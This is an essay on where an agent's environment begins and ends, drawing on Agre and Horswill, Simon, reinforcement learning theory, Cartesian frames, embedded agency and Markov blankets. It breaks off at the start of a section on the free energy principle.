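# Where an agent's environment begins and ends, and why adaptive behaviour needs a theory of the environment

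## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

In artificial intelligence, biology and the philosophy of mind, an *agent* is something that acts, and its *environment* is everything other than the agent that affects what happens to it or what its actions do. A robot in a corridor, a cook in a kitchen and a clerk in a government office are all agents. Textbooks commonly define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, such as wheels or hands. This definition depends on what counts as the environment, because if it is whatever supplies input and takes output, every computer program is an agent. Anyone who wants to explain why an agent does well, or to build one that will, therefore has to say something about where the agent stops, how far its surroundings reach and what they are like.

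Agre and Horswill (1997), in *Lifeworld Analysis*, took a position on all of this in a single paragraph. Philip Agre worked in a communication department and Ian Horswill in a computer science department, and much of their paper explains how a very simple program can run a simulated kitchen. The paragraph comes before any of that, in a short section on the concept of the environment. It contains five claims:

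- The environment starts where the agent leaves off, "at my skin, perhaps".
- It has no clear ending-point.
- Distance need not define it. Circumstances far away belong to a person's environment if they have consequences for that person's life, by telephone for instance.
- Only someone who knows what an agent's environment is like can tell whether a given pattern of behaviour is adaptive, meaning that it serves the agent's goal, or its survival, in that environment.
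- Researchers therefore need a *positive theory* of the environment: a principled account of the structures, dynamics or other attributes "in virtue of which adaptive behavior is adaptive".

### Three questions in one paragraph

The remark about skin concerns the *inner edge*, where the agent stops and its environment starts. The missing end and the telephone concern the *outer extent*, how far the environment reaches in space, in time or along chains of influence. The demand for a positive theory concerns the structure of what lies between the two edges, and someone could settle where both edges are without making any progress on that structure.

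Agre and Horswill say only that the environment's inner edge is "perhaps" the skin, and their introduction gives a reason to doubt that the skin matters much. If an organism and its surroundings are both mechanisms spread out in space, and the same principles explain both, then the surface of the body is no more interesting than any other surface within the larger mechanism. They do not want to take this argument to its conclusion. Their stated aim is to avoid both treating agents as isolated black boxes and dissolving agent and surroundings into one big machine. But their paragraph on the environment offers no test for finding the edge.

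The two claims about outer extent are independent, though easy to confuse. An environment could fade out with distance, as lamplight does, and so have no clear end even though its extent was measured in metres. It could also have a sharp end that has nothing to do with distance. For example, the people whose numbers are in someone's telephone make up a definite list, however far away they live. Agre and Horswill hold both claims. They begin the paragraph with the ordinary spatial picture of an environment, as the fairly stable circumstances that *surround* an individual, and then loosen it with the telephone example.

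Agreeing on where the environment begins and ends would tell us which things to study, but nothing about them. "Everything that is not the robot" applies equally well to the surroundings of a robot in an office corridor, in a flooded mine or on the Moon, so it cannot help anyone decide whether a certain way of moving is a good one. A positive theory describes what the environment is like, rather than only defining it as what is not the agent. This contrast is an interpretation of the word "positive", since Agre and Horswill explain the term without naming its opposite.

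Economists use "positive" differently, for the study of how things are, as opposed to "normative", for the study of how they ought to be. Herbert Simon set the two terms side by side in his 1978 Nobel lecture when he discussed the foundations of political economy. Simon is also the first author Agre and Horswill turn to after their gloss, so they may well have been aware of the economists' sense, and the gloss is compatible with it. But their demand for a positive theory comes directly after a sentence about knowing what an environment is like, and reading "positive" in terms of content explains that order better. Agre's earlier work also supports this reading. *Computational Research on Interaction and Agency* (Agre 1995) described a group of projects that used principled characterisations of agents' interactions with their environments both to analyse living agents and to design artificial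 ones. A theory meant to guide design as well as analysis does not fit neatly into either of the economists' categories.

An engineer could put a robot in a building, watch it for a week and conclude that its behaviour works there. The engineer would then know enough about the building to call the behaviour adaptive, at least for that week, without a principled account of why it works. Researchers disagree about whether such an account is necessary or only desirable.

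### Simon's organisations and Newell and Simon's search spaces

Agre and Horswill trace the history of their question through two episodes, and Simon appears in both. In *Administrative Behavior* (1997, first published in 1947), Simon studied how people in organisations make decisions. In the classical economic model, a person lists every option, works out every consequence and picks the best option. Real people cannot do this because they know only some of the consequences and think of only a few of the options. Yet organisations build ships and put out fires. As Agre and Horswill summarise his explanation, an organisation gives each member a structured environment in which limited decisions turn out good enough. Division of labour compensates for a person's limited ability to master many tasks, structured flows of information for a limited ability to find facts and judge their relevance,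 hierarchy for a limited ability to choose goals, and fixed procedures for a limited ability to invent them.

This is already a small positive theory of an environment, because it identifies particular features of the surroundings and the weakness in the decision-maker that each one compensates for. In Simon's example of a fire department, a fireman can concentrate on fires because the organisation has settled that fires are his business. If the fire chief were free to weigh the whole field of human values, he might decide that parks matter more than fire trucks and turn his department into a recreation department. The form of the explanation is clear enough, though Simon's opening chapter supports it with illustrations like this one and no measurements. *What Simon Says* (Heukelom, 2006) finds the same idea at the centre of Simon's research as a whole, that people organise themselves to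 reach a degree of rationality that no individual could reach alone.

Two details in Simon bear on the boundary, the first of which is training. Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, a lecture note with long quotations from the book, lists five mechanisms by which an organisation influences its members: division of work, standard practices, decisions handed down from above, channels of communication, and training. Agre and Horswill's summary includes close counterparts of the first four but leaves out training. The omission makes sense, because training, as Simon puts it, works "from the inside out". Once a clerk has learnt the approved solutions, part of the organisation's structure is in the clerk's head, and it is no longer obvious whether to count it as environment or as agent. The clerk may make exactly the same decisions by following a rule from memory as by looking up the same rule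 in a binder.

Simonsen also quotes Simon as judging the rationality of members' decisions by the organisation's goals. Loyalty makes an official's choices manageable, but Simon observes that officials come to put the welfare of their own bureau above the general welfare when the two conflict. So the same structure, with the same people in it, can support good decisions relative to one goal and poor ones relative to another.

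The second episode is Simon's work with Allen Newell in the early 1960s on programs that solve problems. Agre and Horswill say this work reduced the environment to the series of choices that a problem presents. *Task environment* came to mean the formal structure of a search space: the positions one can be in, the moves available from each, and the outcomes. This describes chess well, because a chess position has no relevant properties beyond those defined by the rules. It fits a kitchen less well. A search space lists only the differences that matter to a particular agent, given what it can perceive, what it can do and what it wants, so two cooks at the same stove would have different task environments if only one of them could smell burning.

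Agre and Horswill value this way of describing the world and keep it in their own notion of a *lifeworld*, an environment described in terms of the customary activities that go on in it. They object that Newell and Simon, having blurred the difference between agent and surroundings in their analysis of tasks, also blurred it in their theory of how the mind works, and often left it unclear whether problem solving happens wholly in the head or in the course of dealing with physical things. The question hardly arises in chess, because working through a move in thought gives the same result as making it on the board, but imagining the flip of an omelette does not settle whether the omelette will tear. A theory of actions with uncertain outcomes therefore needs some way to distinguish agent from environment, even if the description of the environment depends on the agent.

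### States, actions, policies and goals

Agre and Horswill use a small formal vocabulary, which a simple example can introduce. A robot is in a corridor with five offices, numbered 0 to 4. A *state* is one way the environment can be. Here only the office the robot is at can vary, so there are five states. An *action* is a mapping from states to states. The robot has three: move up, which takes it to the next higher-numbered office; move down, which takes it to the next lower; and stay. The corridor ends at offices 0 and 4, so moving down at 0 or up at 4 leaves the robot where it is. An environment is a pair, E = (S, A), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions.

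An action is a mapping over states, so the description of the environment includes what happens when the robot tries to move down at office 0. The robot contributes only the choice of action. Agre and Horswill call the rule for that choice a *policy*, a mapping p: S → A from each state to the action taken there. They insist that a policy describes behaviour, not the machinery that produces it. One robot might have a motor that turns only one way, while another might use a map and a planning program to work out at every office that it should move down. If both move down at every office, they have the same policy.

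A *goal* G is a set of states, a subset of S. Once a policy is combined with an environment, the system runs by itself, because the state determines the action and the action determines the next state. Agre and Horswill say that a policy *solves* a problem if this process eventually reaches a state in G, and that it *solves the problem and halts* if the process also stays in G after entering it. The policy "always move down" can be tested against three goals.

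| Goal | Starting offices from which the robot reaches the goal | Does it stay there? |
|---|---|---|
| Be at office 0 | All five | Yes |
| Be at office 2 | 2, 3 and 4 | No, it moves on to office 1 |
| Be at office 4 | Only 4 itself | No, it leaves at once |

The policy "always move down" is nearly ideal for a robot whose goal is office 0 (its charger might be there), because it works from every office, takes at most four moves and needs no memory. It is useless for a robot that has to deliver something to office 4 from elsewhere in the corridor. If the goal is office 2, a robot that starts at 0 or 1 never reaches it, and one that starts at 3 or 4 reaches it but keeps going, which is why it helps to distinguish solving from halting. A policy that solves this problem and halts from every start has to depend on the robot's location. It must move up from 0 and 1, move down from 3 and 4, and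 stay at 2.

Whether a policy is adaptive depends on the environment as well as the goal. Simon, in an essay on two senses of rationality, calls behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to given goals within given conditions and constraints. The conditions can change while the goal and the policy stay the same. If the corridor were bent into a ring, so that moving down from office 0 led to office 4, the robot that always moves down would still reach office 0, but it would go past and keep circling. In the straight corridor, the wall at the low end made it halt. That wall is a very small example of the kind of structure a positive theory would have to identify.

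Much current work on agents uses one of two richer models instead. A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, a numerical reward at each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A *partially observable Markov decision process* is the same except that the agent does not see the state itself, only an observation whose probability depends on the state. The corridor is the simple case in which every action has only one possible outcome, a goal replaces the rewards, and the robot always knows which office it is at.

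In each of these models, whoever defines S chooses where the environment begins and ends. In the corridor example, S leaves out the rest of the building, the power supply and the people in the offices. The boundary between the robot and its environment is also a choice. Only the robot's position varies in the corridor, and that is as much a fact about the robot as about its surroundings. Agre and Horswill limit their states to facts about the physical environment, but they add that including the agent's internal states would be straightforward. A modeller could add the robot's memory or battery charge to S without changing the definitions of action, policy and goal.

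## The view that the boundary is a choice of description

Agre and Horswill suggest that the environment begins "perhaps" at the skin. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take, it usually begins further in. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's best-known textbook, give the rule in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors, linkages and sensors are part of the environment, and so are a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office and decides whether to search, wait or go back to recharge. The environment's state consists only of whether the robot's onboard battery is high or low.

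Even the computation of reward is outside the agent, although it presumably happens inside the animal's or robot's body. The reward defines the task, so an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works, for example, and still be unable to solve it.

The rule mentions the agent, so nobody can use it to locate the boundary without first deciding whose control is in question. A program that runs a vat of bacteria might choose target temperatures and leave the heating elements to a lower-level controller. A program that has to move a robot arm quickly and smoothly might choose the voltage at each joint. Sutton and Barto accept that the boundary can lie in different places for different purposes, that several agents with different boundaries can operate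 in one robot, and that a high-level agent's decisions can be part of a low-level agent's environment. In practice, they write, the boundary is settled once someone has selected particular states, actions and rewards. They also set an exercise about whether a driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, the turning force on the tyres, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer or whether it is "a free choice".

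### A robot with a filter on its commands

An example shows what depends on that choice. A robot is one step from its goal and has one try. Its controller, the program that picks the action, can send the command "go" or "stay". A filter between the controller and the wheels replaces "go" with "stay" one time in five, at random. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The controller sends "go".

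An engineer can count the filter as part of the environment, so that the robot's actions are the commands it sends. "Go" then succeeds four times in five, so it is worth 0.8, and no other command is worth more. The engineer can instead count the filter as part of the agent, so that the actions are the signals that reach the wheels. A "go" that reaches the wheels always succeeds, so it is worth 1.

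| The filter is part of | An action is | Value of the best action | What the robot earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | A command from the controller | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The agent | A signal at the wheels | 1 | 0.8 |

The robot is the same in both rows. In the first description, the environment is unreliable and the robot does as well as anything could in it. In the second, the environment is perfectly reliable and the robot makes a mistake one time in five. Moving the boundary therefore changes what a positive theory of the environment would have to include, because the noise is part of the environment only in the first description.

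Sutton and Barto's rule supports the first description if the controller is the decision-maker, because the controller cannot switch the filter off. The second description is useful to a technician who can replace the filter, because the difference between 1 and 0.8 is the gain from replacing it.

### What moves with the boundary and what stays put

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines how much of the theory of reinforcement learning depends on where the boundary is drawn. Its opening example is a program that learns to play video games from the pixels on the screen. Programmers commonly shrink the image before the program's neural network processes it, and they can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. Much of the theory is about a function called Q*, which gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain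 action in a certain state and acts optimally from then on, with later rewards counting for less. In general, Q* differs between the two descriptions.

Jiang lists the other quantities that depend on the boundary, including the optimal policy, its value, and the *Bellman error*, which measures how far a candidate for Q* is from satisfying the equation that links the value of one step to the value of the next. The average return of a fixed policy from the usual starting conditions does not depend on the boundary. Anyone can estimate that return by running the policy many times and averaging the rewards, without saying where the agent ends and its environment begins. This is why the last column of the table has the same number twice.

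Whether a theorem's assumptions hold can also depend on how the environment is described. One common assumption, *realizability*, is that the learner's set of candidate functions contains the true Q*. Jiang's smallest example has two equally frequent situations, A and B, and one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner has only one candidate function, which predicts 0.5 in both situations. Realizability fails because the true values are 1 and 0. But the learner cannot tell A from B, so its problem is indistinguishable from one with a single situation where the action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. In that problem, 0.5 is exactly right and realizability holds.

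Theorists can allow for a misfit by subtracting a penalty from the performance they guarantee. In this example the penalty is 2√0.25, or 1, under the first description and 0 under the second. The learner's average reward is 0.5 under both descriptions, but the guarantee is −0.5 under the first and 0.5 under the second. Since no reward is below 0, any learner would meet a guarantee of −0.5.

Many learning algorithms work the same way wherever someone draws the boundary. Jiang's main case is *Fitted Q-Iteration*, which learns from a stored record of steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It starts with any function from a set of candidates. For each recorded step it computes a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value that the current function assigns to the best next action. It then picks the candidate that comes closest to the targets in squared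 error, and repeats. The algorithm uses states only through the numbers that the candidate functions assign to them. Moving the boundary doesn't change those numbers, so the algorithm behaves the same once the set of candidates is fixed.

Jiang gave this algorithm an analysis with the same property. The usual assumptions require a candidate function to be right at every state. His require it to be right on average, over the distributions of situations that the learner's own policies can bring about. Under these assumptions he proved that the set of candidates contains a function f* that can stand in for Q*, and that after k rounds the learned policy earns at least as much as the policy based on f*, minus

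2/(1−γ) × ( √(Cε)/(1−γ) + γᵏ·Vmax ).

Here γ is the discount factor (below 1), ε is the largest fitting error in any round, C measures how poorly the data cover the situations that matter, and Vmax is the largest possible return. A better fit shrinks the first term and more rounds shrink the second. Redrawing the boundary changes none of this. The guarantee compares the learner with the policy based on f* rather than with the best policy overall, because which policy is best depends on the boundary. Jiang does not ask theorists to abandon boundary-dependent analyses, which make stronger assumptions and are easier to work with.

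He also found an exception among algorithms. *Tree search* picks an action by repeatedly returning to the current state and trying different continuations. On a simulator, a programmer can return to a state by copying the computer's memory, including the random number generator, so that each continuation has a fixed outcome. The programmer can also repeat all the actions and observations from the start, which leaves the outcomes uncertain. Both methods are legitimate, but they return to different states, so the results depend on where the boundary is drawn. In tree search, the boundary is therefore part of what the program does and not just a way of describing it.

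### Four prior commitments

Jiang's results concern quantities that an analyst computes for something already accepted as an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly that the question of whether a system is an agent at all has no answer until someone fixes a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments about how to describe the system. They split Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency into four properties and argued that each needs its own commitment.

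*Individuality* means that the system has a boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Philosophers who argue for an "extended mind" raise similar cases. Somebody has to pick the boundary, which might be a cut in a graph or a Markov blanket (a set of variables that statistically separates the inside from the outside).

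The system must also be the *source of its own action*. A bird flapping its wings seems to qualify, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Kenton and colleagues developed a method for finding agents in a causal model, and they state that the result depends on which variables the model includes. The method can find an agent with one reasonable choice of variables and none with another.

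*Normativity* means that the system has a goal. But even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers trying to infer rewards from behaviour ran into a precise version of this problem, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Ruling out such empty goals requires a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or goals that help explain what the system does.

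The last property is *adaptivity*, meaning that the system's outputs depend on its inputs in pursuit of the goal. Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to. A fixed policy that takes different actions in different states is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change.

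This sense of "adaptive" differs from Agre and Horswill's, in which behaviour is adaptive if it serves a goal. The corridor robot that always moves down is adaptive in their sense when its charger is at office 0, although its output never varies. The robot that heads for office 2 from either side and stops there does vary its output, and by Abel and colleagues' argument it is adaptive on one frame and not on another. Abel and colleagues' argument still bears on Agre and Horswill's sense, because that sense depends on which goal the agent is said to have. The designer's intention can settle the goal of a delivery robot, but for an animal we need a principle for attributing goals before we can ask whether its behaviour serves one.

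The four parts of the argument differ in strength. The cases of the stick and the causal model show that changing the description can change the answer. The point about adaptivity shows only that the word "adaptive" needs a comparison class, which is a weaker claim. Whether a hill is high also depends on which hills we compare it with, but once we have chosen them, a surveyor can settle the matter. Abel and colleagues present their case as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

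### Exchanging the two sides

Another argument for the view rests on a formal symmetry. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, the same researchers (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) start with a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. They define an agent as a function that takes a history of the exchange ending in an observation and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment is a function that takes a history ending in an action and gives a probability for each possible next observation. Swapping the two sets therefore turns every agent into an environment, and vice versa.

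They use this to relate *empowerment*, which is how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes, to *plasticity*, which is how much its observations influence what it later does. Because the roles of agent and environment are interchangeable, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In their example, Alice and Bob play poker, and Alice's actions are Bob's observations. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can place, which makes her more empowered and gives Bob more to react to. They also proved that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over any given period cannot exceed a fixed limit, so an agent cannot maximise both at once.

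The symmetry supports less than it may seem to. Exchanging the names of the two sides does not move the line between them, so it has no bearing on the stick or the filter. The definitions also do not include a goal, so they cannot distinguish a cook from a kitchen. The paper offers the speculation that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. By the paper's own equality, if a thermostat qualifies through its exchange with a room, the room qualifies too. Anyone who finds this absurd will want to add a goal to the definition, and then has to answer the argument about normativity.

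### Cartesian frames

A theory by Scott Garrabrant makes the choice of boundary explicit and gives rules for moving from one choice to another. His original post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, responds to the problem of embedded agents, which are part of the world they act in. The post treats the division into agent and environment as one way of dividing up the world conceptually, not as a basic feature of it. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) presented part of the theory for philosophers in *Cartesian Frames*.

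A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair. When the sets are finite, it is a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. The robot with the filter fits this form. With the controller as agent, and with worlds that differ only in whether the robot reaches the goal, the table is:

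| Agent: the controller | The filter passes the command | The filter blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Send "go" | Goal | No goal |
| Send "stay" | No goal | No goal |

Garrabrant and colleagues call the operation that moves some of the environment's choices into the agent *internalizing*. If the agent is now the controller and the filter together, each row is a pair of choices and there is only one column left, because nothing remains for the environment to vary. Three of the four rows have the same outcome, and the theory allows duplicate rows to be merged:

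| Agent: the controller and the filter | The only environment |
|---|---|
| Send "go" and pass it | Goal |
| Any other combination | No goal |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines three terms that show the difference. An agent can *ensure* an outcome if some row contains only that outcome, and can *prevent* it if some row does not contain it. It *controls* the outcome if it can do both. The controller alone can prevent the robot from reaching the goal by sending "stay", but cannot ensure that the robot gets there. The controller and the filter together control whether it gets there. Swapping the rows and columns of the first table makes the filter the agent and the controller its environment. The filter, too, can prevent success but cannot ensure it.

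What an agent can observe also depends on the frame. In Garrabrant's example, an agent choosing whether to carry an umbrella has two options if it cannot see the weather and four if it can, since it can then also carry the umbrella only in rain or only in sunshine. He defines an agent as able to observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. He proved that an agent cannot both observe and control the same fact, provided the environment has at least one option. If someone redraws the umbrella frame so that the agent includes the weather, the agent chooses whether it rains and can therefore no longer observe rain.

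The reverse operation, *externalizing*, moves some of an agent's choices into the environment. For example, it can shrink the agent from a whole company to one department, whose environment then includes the other departments. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about causal models, where the division between the variables a model explains and those it leaves in the background is specific to each agent, and the environment may contain many other agents.

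Cartesian frames describe the choice of boundary precisely but do not rank the possible choices. The theory assumes that the agent can freely choose among its options, so it is as easy to write a table for a filter or the weather as for a controller. It also has no probabilities yet, so the 0.8 in the example does not appear in the tables. Garrabrant later moved on to *finite factored sets*. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) describes them as an attempt to model how events and guesses depend on each other without taking belief or agency as primitive.

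### Whether the choice is arbitrary

All of this makes a good case that more than one boundary is possible. Abel and colleagues also call the commitments in a frame "arbitrary". Their examples establish this if "arbitrary" means only that the definitions permit several frames. They don't establish the stronger claim that there is no reason to prefer one frame to another, and some of the evidence already described counts against it. For a robot arm that has to move smoothly, voltages are a better choice of action than destinations. This reason comes from the arm's purpose, so someone who holds that the boundary is a choice can easily accept it.

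Jiang's paper contains a harder case, in which the purpose, teaching a learner, stays the same and one boundary is useless for it. A task ends in a reward of 1 with some probability p, never less than a half, and the learner should act so as to raise p. Jiang replaces the random reward with a random move to one of two final situations, each of which gives a reward of 1 for a different action. Nothing changes for a learner that cannot tell the two situations apart. An expert whose boundary lets it tell them apart always picks the right final action and gets 1 whatever p is. Its behaviour is optimal for that boundary, but it has no reason to raise p, so its earlier actions can be anything and the learner gains nothing by copying them.

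The same goes for a boundary that removes chance altogether. Every reinforcement learning problem has an equivalent description in which nothing random happens after the start, because an analyst can move all the random draws to the beginning and store the results in the environment's state. Convenient learning methods for environments without randomness still do not work on every problem described this way, because their targets are the values for an agent that knows all the results in advance. A learner that cannot see the results generally cannot represent those values. Both boundaries are permissible, but the limits on what the learner can perceive make the one that removes chance a bad choice.

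Descriptions also differ in how much information they need to make predictions. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) compares three models of a single interaction. One predicts observations from actions, one predicts actions from observations, and one predicts the whole sequence of actions and observations. In the paper's example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One of the agent's two actions resets the bit by a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit.

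Suppose the reading is wrong one time in five. After a reset and a reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.8. If the agent leaves the bit alone and reads 1 again, the probability rises to about 0.94, and after a third such reading it is about 0.98. An agent could keep reading indefinitely without resetting the bit, so a model that covers every possible course of action has to distinguish infinitely many states. But the controller in the example never leaves the bit alone more than twice before resetting it. Only seven probabilities can then come up, and finitely many states are enough to predict the joint sequence. A model of the controller also needs only finitely many states, since its memory has just three.

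This supports the reply that some frames predict better than others, with two qualifications. First, Baltieri and colleagues kept the line between agent and environment fixed and varied what they modelled, so their result does not show where the line should go. Second, the joint model is small because it predicts only what this controller and this environment will do together, not what would happen if a different controller left the bit alone ten times in a row. Which model predicts better therefore depends on what someone wants to predict.

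A frame can also misdescribe a system. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a preprint that proposes its own theory of agency, warns that a schedule imposed from outside can look like choice if a modeller wrongly treats it as an action. It suggests checking whether changing the supposed action, among the options the agent really has, changes what happens outside the agent. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for selecting frames. They trace this principle to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it is useful to understand certain systems as agents, but leave open whether it is the right one.

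*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different objection, that if it takes an external agent to distinguish a system from its surroundings, there is an infinite regress, since that agent would need another to distinguish it. This is a serious problem for the view that a system becomes an agent by being described as one, but not for the more modest claim that a statement about agency is incomplete until it specifies a frame. An engineer can specify whether the filter counts as part of the agent or the environment even if nobody has distinguished the engineer from their own surroundings.

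The evidence supports only the more modest claim. That claim allows some frames to be better than others, and some of what makes them better does not depend on who is describing the system. Wherever someone draws the boundary, the controller's three memory states are enough to predict its actions because of how the controller works, and an expert's demonstrations are useless to a learner because of what the learner cannot see.

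## The view that the boundary is found in how the world works

Some researchers think the boundary between an agent and its environment exists regardless of who describes it. They try to find it by studying how the world changes over time. The models described so far start from a list of actions and a list of observations, so the boundary is already built into them. Without those lists, the boundary is hard to find, because an animal or a computer is made of the same kind of matter as its surroundings, and nothing in physics marks any of that matter as input or output.

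### Agents without ready-made inputs and outputs

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the usual boundary between agent and environment in two stages. They built on work about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It runs outside its environment with unlimited computing power, and nothing in the environment can damage it.

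Orseau and Ring first moved the agent's program and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes the program it will run next, and the environment returns the program it will actually run, which may be different. The environment can also write observations straight into the agent's memory, so the model no longer needs a separate channel for them. In this model, no learning agent can match all others in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

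In this version a machine outside the environment still runs the agent's program. Orseau and Ring then removed the machine, so that the environment itself computes the agent. The value of a starting program comes from applying this formula step by step:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [ γₜ·u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

Here πₜ is the agent's program and memory at step t, and the sum is over all possible values of πₜ. The term ρ is the probability that the world produces πₜ after what came before, u is a score between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The formula contains no actions or observations. A designer picks the starting program π₁, up to some maximum length, and the world produces every later πₜ.

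Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by the same fixed rule. The agent starts as a square of cells, part of which forms a pattern they call its heart. The score is 1 while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy it, so a good starting square detects and avoids them. The agent and its heart may drift away from the original cells, and Orseau and Ring write that the boundary "may quickly blur or disappear". After the start, πₜ may be only a window onto whatever part of the world the score depends on, which can be the whole grid. So their boundary is sharp only at the first step, where a designer places it. They list its location among the questions their framework lets people ask, but they don't answer it.

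*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same situation informally and drops more of the usual assumptions. It compares Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy has no well-defined inputs and outputs. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a complete model of it or use the usual method of listing all possible worlds and ruling them out. She can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

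Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, and choose the press with the best result. For Emmy, her own action is another fact about the world, and Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the serious problems this can cause with an agent that may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program, which searches for a proof that taking the $5 would earn more than taking the $10. If the program finds a proof, the agent takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

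If the agent could prove the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this can also prove the statement itself, so given enough time it finds the proof and takes the $5. Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't help, because an agent that is certain it will take the $5 has to divide zero by zero to work out what it would get from taking the $10.

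Demski and Garrabrant trace the trouble to an agent that does not know how to separate itself from its environment. This gives the agent a good reason to use some boundary when it reasons, but it is not evidence that the world contains one. Another of their examples suggests that the world does not. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, either robot might think it controls both of them or only itself, depending on where it draws the line around "yourself".

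Later work made parts of this precise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) announced a follow-up to Orseau and Ring by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They used a model based on formal logic to study an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. With naive methods of reasoning, such an agent can put off an important task forever. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines joint AIXI, an embedded variant of AIXI that treats its actions as the product of the same rules that produce its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this variant fails. The paper has both positive and negative results about it, so dropping the special status of actions is not hopeless from the start.

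None of this explains how an agent comes to have a boundary. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that a widely used definition of intelligence, as an ability to achieve goals in many environments, assumes an agent with a clear boundary and leaves out the gradual processes by which agent and environment become distinct. An obvious biological example of such a process is a living cell building its own membrane, and one school of theorists has tried to turn this example into a general test.

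### Markov blankets

The test relies on an idea from statistics. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables b that separates some internal variables μ from some external variables η. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives the condition:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) × p(μ | b)

Once someone knows b, they can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside, and vice versa. In the paper, a brain's blanket consists of the sense receptors and the muscles, and a bacillus's blanket consists of the cell membrane and the actin filaments.

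A chain of five variables, A–B–C–D–E, shows how much the condition determines. A is the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and each later variable copies the one before it, with an error one time in ten. B and D are related, because both are 1 with probability 0.41, whereas two unrelated coins would both be 1 with probability 0.25. If C is known to be 1, B and D are each 1 with probability 0.9, and both are 1 with probability 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9. B and D are no longer related once C is known, so C separates A and B from D and E.

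Other variables in the same chain also separate:

| Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | D and E |
| D and E | C | A and B |
| C | B and D | A and E |
| A | B | C, D and E |
| A and E | B and D | C |

There are fourteen ways to choose an inside that leave something outside, and all of them satisfy the condition. In the last row, the inside is not in one piece. Judea Pearl, who introduced the concept in 1988, originally counted any separating set as a blanket, while many writers now reserve the word for the smallest one. The stricter usage rules out none of the choices in the table, because every blanket there is already the smallest for its inside. The condition gives no way to choose the inside, though in this chain that choice determines the blanket. The first two rows also show that the two sides can change places, so the formula does not distinguish an agent from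 its environment.

### From a model's variables to an organism's edge

Theorists apply this idea to biology using the *free energy principle*, a mathematical framework that Karl Friston and his colleagues developed. According to the principle, any self-organising system keeps itself going by minimising variational free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly the system's implicit model of the world fits its sensory input. These theorists divide a blanket into *sensory* states, through which the outside affects the inside, and *active* states, through which the inside affects the outside.

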